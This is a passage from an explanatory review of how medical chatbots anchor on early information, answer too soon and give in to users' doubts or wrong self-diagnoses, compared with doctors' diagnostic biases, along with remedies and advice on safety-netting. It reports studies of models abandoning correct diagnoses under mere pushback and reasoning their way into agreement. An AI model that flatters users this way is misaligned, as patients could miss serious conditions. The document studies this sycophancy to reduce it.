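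When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When the instructions also reminded the models to recall the facts about the drugs, each refused 47 and gave the right reason. The models already had the information but didn't use it until the instructions changed. In Mamede's experiments, by contrast, doctors who knew more about how to tell similar diseases apart made fewer errors, so teaching helped.

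The drug test is an easy case, though, because a model can store the fact that two names refer to one drug, while it has no stored answer to whether the traveller has a clot. The models tested are also old now. And a model that obeys an instruction to write something false hasn't necessarily changed its assessment.

A chatbot can also agree with a user by not questioning an assumption. Manoranjan and colleagues, citing Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), write that models accommodate users' assumptions instead of challenging them. GPT-5's instructions for removing a splinter from a diabetic woman's red toe fit that description.

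### Stopping too soon

Premature closure is a closer match between doctors and chatbots. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work, including MediQ, a 2024 benchmark for models that ask questions, had documented models answering too early. The paper's own experiment shows how much answering too early worsens their performance.

Researchers split 1,035 cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the models saw the question and the possible answers at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information before answering. They still gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models on the MedQA exam cases.

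| Model | All facts at once | First answer | Answer after the last fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 |

The last two columns leave out cases in which the model never answered, which made up 21.7% of Claude's cases. Med42, a model with extra medical training, almost always answered before it had seen any facts about the patient.

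GPT-5-mini answered too early but didn't anchor on its answer. As more facts arrived, it changed from a wrong answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in only 1.7%. An anchored model would have kept many more of its wrong answers.

This recovery depended on the researchers, who kept supplying facts after the model had answered, which a real user may not do. If the chatbot tells the traveller to rest the muscle, the conversation may end before they mention the sore calf. GPT-5-mini got 95.0% right when the researchers withheld the question until the end, but that isn't possible when a user opens with "Have I pulled a muscle?"

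Doctors seem to be better than chatbots at waiting for more information before they decide. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models and three expert clinicians the same 50 simulated triage conversations in stages and let them choose when to commit to a level of urgency. Most of the models committed earlier than the clinicians. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct level, the clinicians scored at least 0.887 and the best model scored 0.295. But the models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 on a larger set of cases when they received the completed medical record, so much of their difficulty lay in following a conversation.

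Asking more questions isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models interviewed simulated patients who had up to four conditions at once. None found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of the interviews. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a simple decision tree but got less information from the answers, and further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses. Doctors make a similar mistake, known as satisfaction of search, when they find one disease and stop looking for a second.

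### Does the order of the facts matter?

A strict test of anchoring changes only the order of the facts. Fang and colleagues did this by placing laboratory results at turn 2, 5 or 10 of a ten-turn case. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10.

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases. The drop also overstates the effect, because in cases of similar length GPT-5-mini usually answered by about turn 4, whatever it had seen. The result still suggests that a striking early finding can trigger an early answer, which is again premature closure. It doesn't show that the model gave the finding too much weight afterwards.

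When Srirag and colleagues deleted the opening exchange of their triage conversations, in which the patient states the main complaint, it changed how well the models judged urgency. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. The researchers describe this as anchoring on the main complaint. However, when they moved the opening exchange to the end, the models' final scores returned to normal. If the models gave extra weight to whatever came first, the complaint should have lost some of its influence when it came last. The content of the complaint seems to have mattered more than its position. Shuffling the whole conversation changed the scores, but that may be because a shuffled conversation is harder to follow.

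The models still failed to use later evidence properly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could identify warning signs in the later exchanges, and they found more in urgent cases. But in the four open-weight models, the probability assigned to the correct level of urgency fell by a factor of roughly two to six from the start to the end of the conversation. Like an anchored doctor, these models didn't adjust properly to new information, even if the position of the first complaint wasn't the reason.

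Kesmen and colleagues ran consultations twice with the same patients, who each had two diseases, and opened with findings from a different disease each time. GPT-5.6 anchored on the disease that the first findings suggested and kept asking about it. The order had a strong effect, but partly because it changed which facts the model collected. The doctors in Meyer and colleagues' simulator also collected facts based on what they heard first, examining the legs after hearing "embolism".

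The way a patient tells the story can also affect a chatbot's diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 11 models on the same clinical facts told in different voices. In one case, eight models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the voice was clinical, and eight chose Lewy body dementia when it was what the paper calls a cultural voice. Larger models were more accurate, but the researchers found no sign that the voice affected them less.

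### An objection that names no disease

Anchoring might explain why a chatbot accepts "I think I've pulled a muscle" in a first message, but it can't explain why doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations in Manoranjan and colleagues' test. The earliest hypothesis in those conversations was the model's own diagnosis, so anchoring and premature closure would both have led the model to keep it. The patient named no disease, so there was also no rival diagnosis for the model to favour through confirmation bias.

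Low confidence doesn't explain it either. After bare doubt, MedGemma-27B dropped 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, compared with 1.9% after a practical question.

The changed answers could have more innocent explanations. Users probably question wrong answers more often than right ones, so an objection is some evidence of a mistake, though weak. A model might also interpret "Are you sure?" as a request for a different answer. Either could justify a second look at the symptoms, but would hardly justify changing the answer so often when the symptoms haven't changed.

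The effect of a suggestion also depends on who makes it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports a test in which five models received a misleading diagnosis with each case. Presenting the same diagnosis as a specialist's opinion multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by 2.92. This deference may be rational, because specialists are usually right, and doctors defer to them too.

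Christophe and colleagues offer a better test of whether models weigh expertise sensibly. They added "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong option to medical exam questions. In a second version, the user also claimed to be a medical expert. In a third, they instead told the model in the system instructions that it was assisting a medical expert. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each version.

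| Model | Wrong suggestion only | User claims expertise | Instructions mention expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 | 8.3 |

The suggested answer was the same in every version, and the last two versions gave the model nearly the same information about the user. A model anchoring on the answer, or giving sensible weight to expertise, should have reacted about equally to those two. But the models reacted much more when the claim came directly from the user.

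Deference to the user doesn't explain everything, however. ChatGPT Health changed its advice in some borderline cases after the user merely passed on a friend's opinion.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering could make a model's diagnosis more reliable by making it check the symptoms, or it could produce more convincing justifications for agreeing with the patient. There is evidence for both effects.

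Christophe and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models that reason first with versions that answer directly. They measured how often a model replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one, adjusting for random switching. In the smallest pair, reasoning raised this rate from 19% to 26%. In the two larger pairs, it lowered the rate from 12% to 8% and from 11% to 9%.

They also report that the reasoning versions gave in far more when the user claimed to be an expert, and used their reasoning to justify the wrong answer. But the paper's appendix lists identical scores for these models with and without the claim of expertise, so its figures don't support that conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B, another reasoning model, lost only 1.6 points of accuracy when the user claimed to be an expert.

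Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the point at which the reasoning goes wrong. Four small reasoning models answered school science questions after a conversation in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko had the model finish its answer 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If leaving it out raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, the sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor". (The term refers to a sentence that commits the model to agreeing, and not to anchoring on early information.)

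In one example, the question was what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation, and mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model's odds at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by about 220 to 1. After it wrote a sentence about the village, they favoured the user's answer by about 11 to 1.

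Duszenko sorted 1,462 such sentences from one of the models, and 41% were plausible but false justifications. They tended to come early, often in the first 5% to 15% of the reasoning. In all four models, a test of internal activity could identify the coming agreement only somewhat better than chance before the reasoning began, but more reliably by the anchor sentence. This suggests that the reasoning helps produce the agreement instead of just explaining a decision the model had already made. The largest of these models had only eight billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the same is true of leading chatbots.

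The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In one of Duszenko's models, the word "user" appeared ten times as often in sentences that led to agreement as in those that led to a correct answer, which contained more scientific terms. Ping and colleagues found similarly that, on medical questions, models that mostly re-examined their earlier answer gave in far more often than those that kept to the medical question. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that making a model reason about the symptoms would make it less likely to give in.

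Reasoning also did little to help models use later evidence. In Srirag and colleagues' triage test, it slightly improved one small model and none of the others. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a reasoning model kept attributing a patient's illness to infection through three rounds of new data and never identified the return of a blood disorder.

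### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

The comparison with doctors works best for a chatbot's first answer. In both cases, an early suggestion can narrow the search so that the fact that would have corrected the mistake is never collected. Methods that make doctors consider more alternatives could plausibly help a chatbot too, although they would have to work where the doctor's reasons for haste are absent. According to Martínez and Martínez, time pressure, interruptions, tiredness and managing several patients all make doctors more prone to bias. The models in Fang and colleagues' experiment answered too soon without any of these pressures.

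Emotion also seems to affect doctors and chatbots differently. Difficult patients made doctors less accurate, perhaps because coping with them took up attention. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warmth training raised chatbots' error rate by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, but anger did not significantly change the increase. These figures cover only the extra errors from warmth training, so an angry user might still affect an ordinary chatbot's accuracy.

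The comparison between chatbots and doctors is weakest when the user objects to a diagnosis. Doctors sometimes give in to patients, but they can do so without changing the diagnosis. The doctor who wrote a delayed antibiotic prescription for a worried father, for example, kept to the diagnosis of an ear infection, whereas chatbots often change theirs. It's hard to say how large this difference is, because the experiments that planted a wrong diagnosis didn't have patients question the doctor's conclusion.

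## Which methods keep an early suggestion from distorting the diagnosis?

The methods with the best evidence make the diagnostician compare specific alternatives with the facts of the case. They produce small gains in both doctors and chatbots, while general warnings about bias do little for either. A chatbot can also diagnose the case from a copy of the message with the patient's theory deleted, which isn't possible for a doctor who has already heard the theory.

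### Leaving the suggestion out

One remedy is to record only symptoms at intake. Under this rule, a triage nurse in the emergency departments that Ly and colleagues studied would write "short of breath, both legs swollen" instead of "SOB/CHF". The clinical evidence for it is indirect and comes from the experiments with planted diagnoses, in which some participants heard no suggestion.

Leaving out every suggestion also loses the correct ones. Of the students in Meyer and colleagues' simulator, 92% recognised the heart attack with no suggestion, 94% with the correct one and 27% with the wrong one. If a proportion p of suggestions are correct, the expected percentage of correct diagnoses with suggestions is:

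94p + 27(1 − p)

This reaches 92 only when p is about 0.97, so for this patient the students would do better without suggestions unless at least about 97% of the suggestions were right.

Leaving suggestions out may not help in harder cases. Interns in Staal and colleagues' study showed no loss of accuracy from a wrong suggestion, so they might have gained nothing from working without suggestions. A suggestion can help most when the doctor would probably have missed the diagnosis and do most harm when the doctor would probably have found it.

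Notes can be biased towards a diagnosis without naming it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) had 34 London family doctors consult with actors playing patients. About three-quarters of the doctors wrote nothing until the end of the consultation, when they may remember mainly what fits their final diagnosis. With software that prompted them to enter findings during the consultation, the doctors recorded an average of 12.35 coded symptoms and signs, compared with 1.64 without it.

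Chatbot users describe their own cases and may leave out what doesn't fit the diagnosis they suspect, so a form with a specific question about each symptom is probably safer than an empty text box. Zuo and colleagues suggest such forms but didn't test them.

Researchers tested three instructions on models that talked with a biased simulated patient, who holds to a wrong diagnosis throughout. The first was to separate objective data from the patient's subjective statements before deciding. The second was to consider all relevant medical aspects, and the third was to look out for bias in what the patient said. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

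| Model | Separate facts from opinions | Consider all medical aspects | Look out for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.9 | +4.8 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.0 | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +2.5 | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.0 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −2.5 | +4.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −5.9 | +4.6 | +7.8 |

Instructing the models to separate facts from opinions made four of the six worse. The instruction leaves the patient's theory in the text the model reads, so the theory can still influence the answer. Some models may also have done the extra step badly.

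In a stricter version, one model would copy the facts into a record that leaves out the patient's theory, and another would diagnose from that record alone. The nearest clinical evidence is an experiment covered in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016), a review of 28 studies. Doctors in the experiment became more accurate when they reconsidered a case without its misleading detail, but just warning them about misleading details made no difference.

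Deleting a patient's theory can remove useful evidence. *The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026) makes a related point about an experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, in which a striking but misleading finding made students less accurate. Norman argues that the finding was, to the students, one more piece of clinical information, and that a program that only calculated probabilities would also have moved towards the wrong disease.

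A chatbot that deleted the self-diagnosis of the woman with recurrent urinary infections would likewise lose useful evidence. Deletion can also remove facts. Deleting "I pulled a muscle lifting my suitcase" would remove the fact that the patient lifted a suitcase along with the theory that they pulled a muscle. The chatbot should therefore set the theory aside while it forms its own list of diagnoses, and consider it afterwards.

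### Listing alternatives before testing any of them

Doctors who see a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation diagnose slightly more accurately. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which 297 family doctors in England diagnosed nine simulated patients online and could ask for any information they wanted. In every case, a more common disease explained some of the symptoms. For example, a pulmonary embolism could be mistaken for a chest infection, and angina for muscular pain.

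Some doctors saw a list of 9 to 22 possible diagnoses before they asked anything. Others gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the diseases that their questions hadn't ruled out. The rest saw no list. Accuracy was 63% with no list and 69% with the early list, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. Accuracy with the late list was 65%, and its difference from no list could be due to chance.

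Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that help has to come early. But they compared the early and late lists only with no list, not with each other, and the four-point gap between the two could also be due to chance.

The 2017 simulation with actors found a somewhat larger gain. Each doctor saw six patients with their usual computer records. At least a day later, they saw six others with software that displayed a list as soon as the doctor entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and consultations didn't become significantly longer.

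Because the session with the software always came second, practice might explain some of the improvement. The researchers found no significant practice effect within either session. But they estimated that in the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each patient. Over six patients, that would compound to a 77% rise, more than the 41% they attribute to the software. The 2014 trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning doctors to see a list or not.

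Nobody told the doctors a wrong diagnosis in either trial, so the results show only that a list helps when the first idea is the doctor's own. That idea may be easier to give up than a theory the patient keeps repeating.

It isn't clear why lists help. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* cites research in which doctors who thought of several diagnoses early asked more questions, but the early list in the 2014 trial didn't lead doctors to ask more. Kourtidis and colleagues expected lists to make doctors less certain and found no consistent effect. In the simulation with actors, doctors were slightly more certain with the software than without it (8.01 against 7.61 out of 10). Perhaps a list helps simply by including a disease the doctor would not otherwise have considered.

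A chatbot can write its own list of possible diagnoses. The closest test of this comes from Zuo and colleagues, who instructed models to consider all relevant medical aspects. This was the only one of their three instructions that helped every model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro regained just over half of the accuracy they had lost when the patient was biased, but GPT-3.5 Turbo regained only 4.6 of 39 points.

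The patient's theory was already in the models' input when they considered alternatives, so their list wasn't independent of it. The comparison also covers only the biased patient. If the instruction would help as much with the neutral patient, it improves the models' diagnoses in general but doesn't make them harder to mislead.

### Arguing against the first idea

Deliberate reflection takes more work than reading a list. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure in which the doctor reads the case, gives an initial diagnosis, and then writes down the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those it predicts that are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each. For the air traveller, the pain on breathing would support "pulled muscle", but a sore calf since the flight would count against it or need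 a separate explanation.

Reflection had the most consistent results in Lambe and colleagues' review, with some benefit in all five studies. But overlapping research teams ran four of the five, and the benefit may have come partly from spending longer on the case.

A later experiment with 186 medical students found no benefit from reflecting on alternative diagnoses (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). Each student was given four written cases. Students who wrote down their first impression got 47% of the cases right, compared with 42% for those who reflected on two alternatives and 41% for those who reflected on six.

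The students who reflected named the correct disease at some point in about 70% of cases, so they often thought of the right diagnosis and then chose another. They changed their first answer in 70 cases, from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. Listing alternatives can't help much if the person doesn't know how to choose between them. Those asked for six alternatives listed only about three on average, which suggests that a short list provides most of the benefit.

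Reflection may also do little to change a doctor's confidence. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports a dermatology experiment in which reflection made students more accurate but barely changed their confidence, so their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right.

"Consider the opposite" is a simpler technique in which people give reasons why their first idea might be wrong. Kourtidis and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced overconfidence, anchoring and confirmation bias. But chatbots already change their diagnoses too readily when a user expresses doubt, so an instruction to argue against their first answer could easily make them abandon a correct one. A safer instruction would let the model change its diagnosis only if it can name a finding that fits the alternative better. None of Zuo and colleagues'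 three instructions included a condition like this.

### Checklists, warnings and less randomness

Checklists have had mixed results, and their content seems to matter. In one study that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, a checklist of possible diagnoses improved accuracy compared with intuitive diagnosis, but a checklist of biases to avoid did not. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, describes a symptom checklist that did no better than usual care.

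Teaching doctors about bias has a poor record. Three of the courses in Lambe and colleagues' review were evaluated on test cases, and none significantly improved performance. Instructions to reason in a particular way did little better, making no significant difference in five of seven studies. Lambe and colleagues suggest that such instructions may amount to telling people to think harder.

Two other experiments also found no benefit from prompting clinicians to think in a particular way. In *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator*, instructions to use both intuition and analysis did not lead trainees at any of three levels of experience to give the correct diagnosis a higher probability. *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that "SLOW", a memory aid meant to make doctors slow down and think about a case, made no difference to accuracy.

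On average, these tools probably improve diagnostic accuracy slightly. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments. The average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29) after excluding three experiments in which participants had practised with the tool beforehand. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

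Zuo and colleagues instructed chatbots to look out for bias, with similarly uneven results. The instruction helped GPT-3.5 Turbo by 7.8 points but made two of the other models worse. Their explanation is that a biased account of an illness also contains plausible symptoms, so a model can't easily identify the unreliable parts. This matches the clinical pattern, in which prompting people to consider other diagnoses works better than telling them to beware of bias. But changes of two or three points may be partly noise.

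Zuo and colleagues also tried making the models less random. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. At temperature T, the chance of each option is proportional to:

(its chance at temperature 1)^(1/T)

If the biased patient's story leads a model to give muscle strain a 55% probability and embolism 45%, the model will answer "embolism" 45% of the time at temperature 1, 34% of the time at 0.3, and never at 0. Lowering the temperature makes the model's answers more consistent, which helps only if its most probable answer is right.

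With the neutral patient, lowering the temperature raised accuracy by up to 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the biased patient, it did not consistently help, and it reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by as much as 13.3 points.

### Learning what separates similar diseases

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly's students named the right disease as a possibility more often than they chose it as their diagnosis. Training people to tell similar diseases apart addresses that problem directly. In the Brazilian experiment, *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, residents spent two hours on written cases of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case they compared the possible diagnoses, underlined the findings that several shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and checked their work against tables that experts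 had filled in.

When the researchers tried to bias the residents a week later, those who had practised on the relevant group of diseases averaged 0.40 for diagnostic accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for those who had practised on the other group. Even the residents with relevant practice got most of these difficult cases wrong.

Doctors benefited only on the diseases they had practised, so protecting them against every misleading suggestion this way would take a great deal of practice.

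A chatbot may not need the practice, since a large model's training data probably included the relevant facts. The difficulty is getting it to use them. In the drug-name experiment, a reminder to recall the facts made GPT-4 refuse more of the illogical requests. A similar instruction for diagnosis would have the chatbot list the findings that distinguish the most likely diagnoses before it evaluates the user's theory.

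*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly predicts that AI will be most useful to doctors when it helps them distinguish between competing diagnoses. But none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

### Passing the conversation to a second model

Of the remedies Zuo and colleagues tested, having another model make the diagnosis worked best. One of the six ordinary models talked with the patient for three rounds, and the reasoning model o1-mini then made a diagnosis from the whole conversation. Accuracy with the biased patient rose by roughly 10 to 39 percentage points for five of the six models.

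The gain must have come from o1-mini's ability, not from separating diagnosis from conversation. In the comparison condition, the ordinary model also diagnosed after the conversation had ended, using the complete record and the same procedure, so the only difference was which model read the record.

The table separates general ability from resistance to the patient's theory. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of correct diagnoses with the biased patient. The last two show how many percentage points lower that percentage was than with the neutral patient.

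| Model that talked with the patient | Correct, same model diagnoses | Correct, o1-mini diagnoses | Points lost, same model | Points lost, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 72.8 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8 | 75.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5 | 67.3 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 67.2 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5 | 65.8 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 14.8 |

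For Gemini 1.5 Pro, handing the record to o1-mini added 9.7 points with the biased patient and 8.2 with the neutral one, so most of the gain came from o1-mini's better general ability. Zuo and colleagues report that this recovered 138.6% of the accuracy lost to the bias. The figure exceeds 100% only because the calculation counts o1-mini's generally better diagnoses as resistance to bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gains were 38.7 points with the biased patient and 14.5 with the neutral one, so o1-mini resisted the patient's suggestion much better than that model did.

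With GPT-4o, the handover made the system more vulnerable. It added 2.9 points with the neutral patient and lost one with the biased patient.

Splitting the work was less accurate than letting the stronger model, o1-mini, also conduct the conversation. On its own, o1-mini was correct 85.1% of the time with the biased patient, more often than any of the pairs, and it lost less accuracy to the bias. Zuo and colleagues favour the split because o1-mini costs more to run and isn't designed for fluent conversation, but their experiment didn't measure how good the conversations were for patients.

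The pairs probably did worse because of the record. It contained the patient's slanted account and the first model's replies, which may have agreed with that account. A weaker model may also have asked less useful questions. To test whether separation can help, researchers could give the same model two versions of each record, one complete and one without the patient's theory and the first model's opinions.

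### The traveller's case, step by step

The example below combines these methods into one procedure and applies it to the air traveller's message. All its probabilities are invented. The trials described above test parts of the procedure but not the whole sequence.

One method is to have the chatbot extract the facts first and put the patient's own diagnosis in a separate note. For example, a 45-year-old who came home on a long flight two days ago might report a sharp chest pain on breathing in and add, "I think I've pulled a muscle." The chatbot would record the age, flight and pain as facts and move the comment about the muscle to the note. Removing a misleading detail helped doctors, but telling models to separate facts from opinions mostly didn't help when both stayed in view.

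Next, the chatbot lists possible diagnoses from the facts alone, perhaps giving muscle strain 55%, a chest infection 20%, embolism 10% and everything else 15%. It should start from how common each disease is in similar patients. Martínez and Martínez point out that this base rate can be a useful anchor, because people otherwise tend to neglect it. Listing diagnoses early has helped doctors in trials. The models in Zuo and colleagues' test also did better when they considered alternatives, though they had already received the patient's theory.

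The chatbot then returns to the traveller's theory and asks why they believe it. The traveller says they lifted a heavy suitcase on the way home. If people with a strain are twice as likely to report this as people with any other cause, the probability of a strain rises to 71% and that of an embolism falls to 6%. The chatbot counts the lifting as evidence but gives the theory itself no further weight, because the lifting is the traveller's only reason for it.

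This is the riskiest step, because a misleading suggestion can still do harm when it comes late. In a study by Al Essa and colleagues, students had an average accuracy of 0.27 without the misleading finding, 0.11 when it came at the beginning of the case and 0.17 when it came at the end. They gave the wrong diagnosis that the finding suggested in 33% of cases when it came early, 30% when it came late and 13% when it was absent. The researchers had told them to work fast, which may have made them easier to mislead.

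Chatbots have a similar weakness. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, models that had already made their own list still sometimes moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top. An independent list is not enough if the model can freely rewrite it. Ordinary software could calculate the probability of each diagnosis from published likelihood ratios, so that the user's insistence couldn't change the result. The model would still have to identify the facts correctly, and good ratios may not exist for many symptoms.

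Next, the chatbot chooses the question whose answer could change the list most. Suppose pressing on the chest hurts in half of people without an embolism and a quarter of those with one. Asking about it would change the probability of embolism from 6% to 3% if it hurts, or 9% if it doesn't. In the earlier hypothetical, 40% of people with an embolism and 10% of those without one had a swollen leg. Asking about the leg would change the probability to 22% if it is swollen, or 4% if it isn't, so the chatbot should ask about the leg first. Training doctors to recognise such distinguishing findings improved their diagnoses. Chatbots that asked follow-up questions also did better in the Fitbit trial, but that trial didn't test whether they chose the most useful questions.

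The traveller answers that one calf has been swollen since the flight, and the chatbot revises the list.

| Information used | Muscle strain | Chest infection | Embolism | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the first message | 55% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Adding the suitcase | 71% | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Adding the swollen calf | 59% | 11% | 22% | 8% |

Some models revise their answers well when given new facts. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini changed from a wrong answer to the right one far more often than the reverse.

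Muscle strain is still the leading diagnosis at the end, though the chance of a clot has more than doubled since the first message. A chatbot that kept only the leading diagnosis would give this traveller the same answer as one that had accepted muscle strain from the start.

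## How should a chatbot answer someone who already has a diagnosis in mind?

The chatbot should ask what makes the person suspect that diagnosis, name any serious alternative, and say what care they need and how soon. Family doctors have long done versions of all three. Researchers know a fair amount about how often doctors do these things and how patients feel about them, but much less about whether they prevent wrong diagnoses.

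### Asking what the patient thinks

British family doctors learn to explore a patient's ideas, concerns and expectations, meaning what the patient thinks is wrong, what they fear, and what they want from the doctor. The air traveller thinks they have pulled a muscle. They might fear a heart attack and might expect only advice on painkillers.

*Ideas, concerns, expectations, and effects on life (ICEE) in GP consultations* (Edwards, Sellers and colleagues, 2023) analysed 92 filmed consultations in the west of England. Patients volunteered an idea about their problem in 78% of them, and doctors asked for one in 18%. A third of the ideas were specific diagnoses, such as a torn shoulder muscle. Fewer than half of the patients volunteered a concern, and doctors asked about expectations in only three consultations.

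Patients who voiced an idea were more often "very satisfied" afterwards, but the estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 10.7, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 72). The link was not significant when the doctor had asked for the idea, so this is poor evidence that asking makes patients more satisfied.

Asking about concerns hasn't clearly improved treatment either. Blair, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children*, randomised 294 English practices. Half received a package for children with coughs and similar infections, in which clinicians asked about the parents' concerns, calculated the child's risk of hospital admission and handed out a leaflet. Over a year, pharmacies dispensed 155 antibiotic items per 1,000 children in these practices and 157 in the others. Hospital admissions were no higher with the package.

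Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024) pooled similar studies in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*. Written advice alone was associated with less antibiotic prescribing than usual care (odds ratio 0.66), but written advice combined with asking about parents' concerns was associated with more (odds ratio 1.89). The evidence is weak, and the two results come from different trials. One possible explanation is that doctors mistook parents' concerns for requests for antibiotics.

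For a chatbot, "What makes you think so?" is a better question than "What do you think it is?", which mostly prompts the user to repeat their self-diagnosis.

### Telling people when to seek care

Safety-netting means telling patients which changes should make them seek care and how soon. Roger Neighbour, who coined the term in 1987, advised doctors to ask themselves what they expected to happen if they were right, how they would know if they were wrong, and what they would do then.

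Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, reviewed 95 documents on giving such advice. They recommend explaining the uncertainty, naming specific warning signs, and inviting patients to return even if their symptoms haven't changed, because some fear that doctors will think they are wasting time. Only two of the documents were randomised trials, and most of the research was qualitative.

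Doctors often leave out important details when they give safety-netting advice, which tells patients what to do if their symptoms persist or get worse. Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, analysed 96 recorded calls and found such advice in 58. In 60 of the 93 pieces of advice, the doctor didn't say how soon to act. Of the 55 patients who received advice and answered a question about it, 38 remembered it. Another 13 patients reported receiving advice that the researchers couldn't find in the recording. Only four calls came with anything in writing. A chatbot has an advantage here because its users can reread its advice.

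It's less clear whether safety-netting makes patients safer. In Burvenich and colleagues' analysis, written advice reduced return visits for sick children (odds ratio 0.74), which is good only if the avoided visits were unnecessary. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* (2019) suggests that trials comparing care with and without safety-netting might be unethical, because guidelines already recommend it. Burvenich and colleagues did find 27 randomised trials, but their analysis focused on antibiotics, return visits, and parents' knowledge and satisfaction, so it can't show whether the advice helps catch missed diagnoses.

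### Admitting uncertainty

Many people want to hear that a diagnosis is uncertain, even though it worries them. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 British adults two videos of a doctor discussing either a headache or a change in bowel habit. An estimated 64% preferred the video in which the doctor expressed more uncertainty, although it raised their worry by 1.14 points on a 10-point scale. It had no clear effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they would seek help if the symptoms persisted.

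A chatbot that is unsure should name the likely diagnoses, writing "this could be a strain or a clot" instead of "I'm not sure what this is." *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach et al., 2022) describes an experiment with 71 parents, who had less trust in a doctor who said they were "not sure" than in one who named the likely diagnoses, and were less inclined to follow the unsure doctor's advice.

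Leaving out alternative diagnoses can be dangerous. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes a study of patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Their doctors had often given them a working diagnosis of a harmless condition without discussing what else it could be.

### Making users check their own evidence

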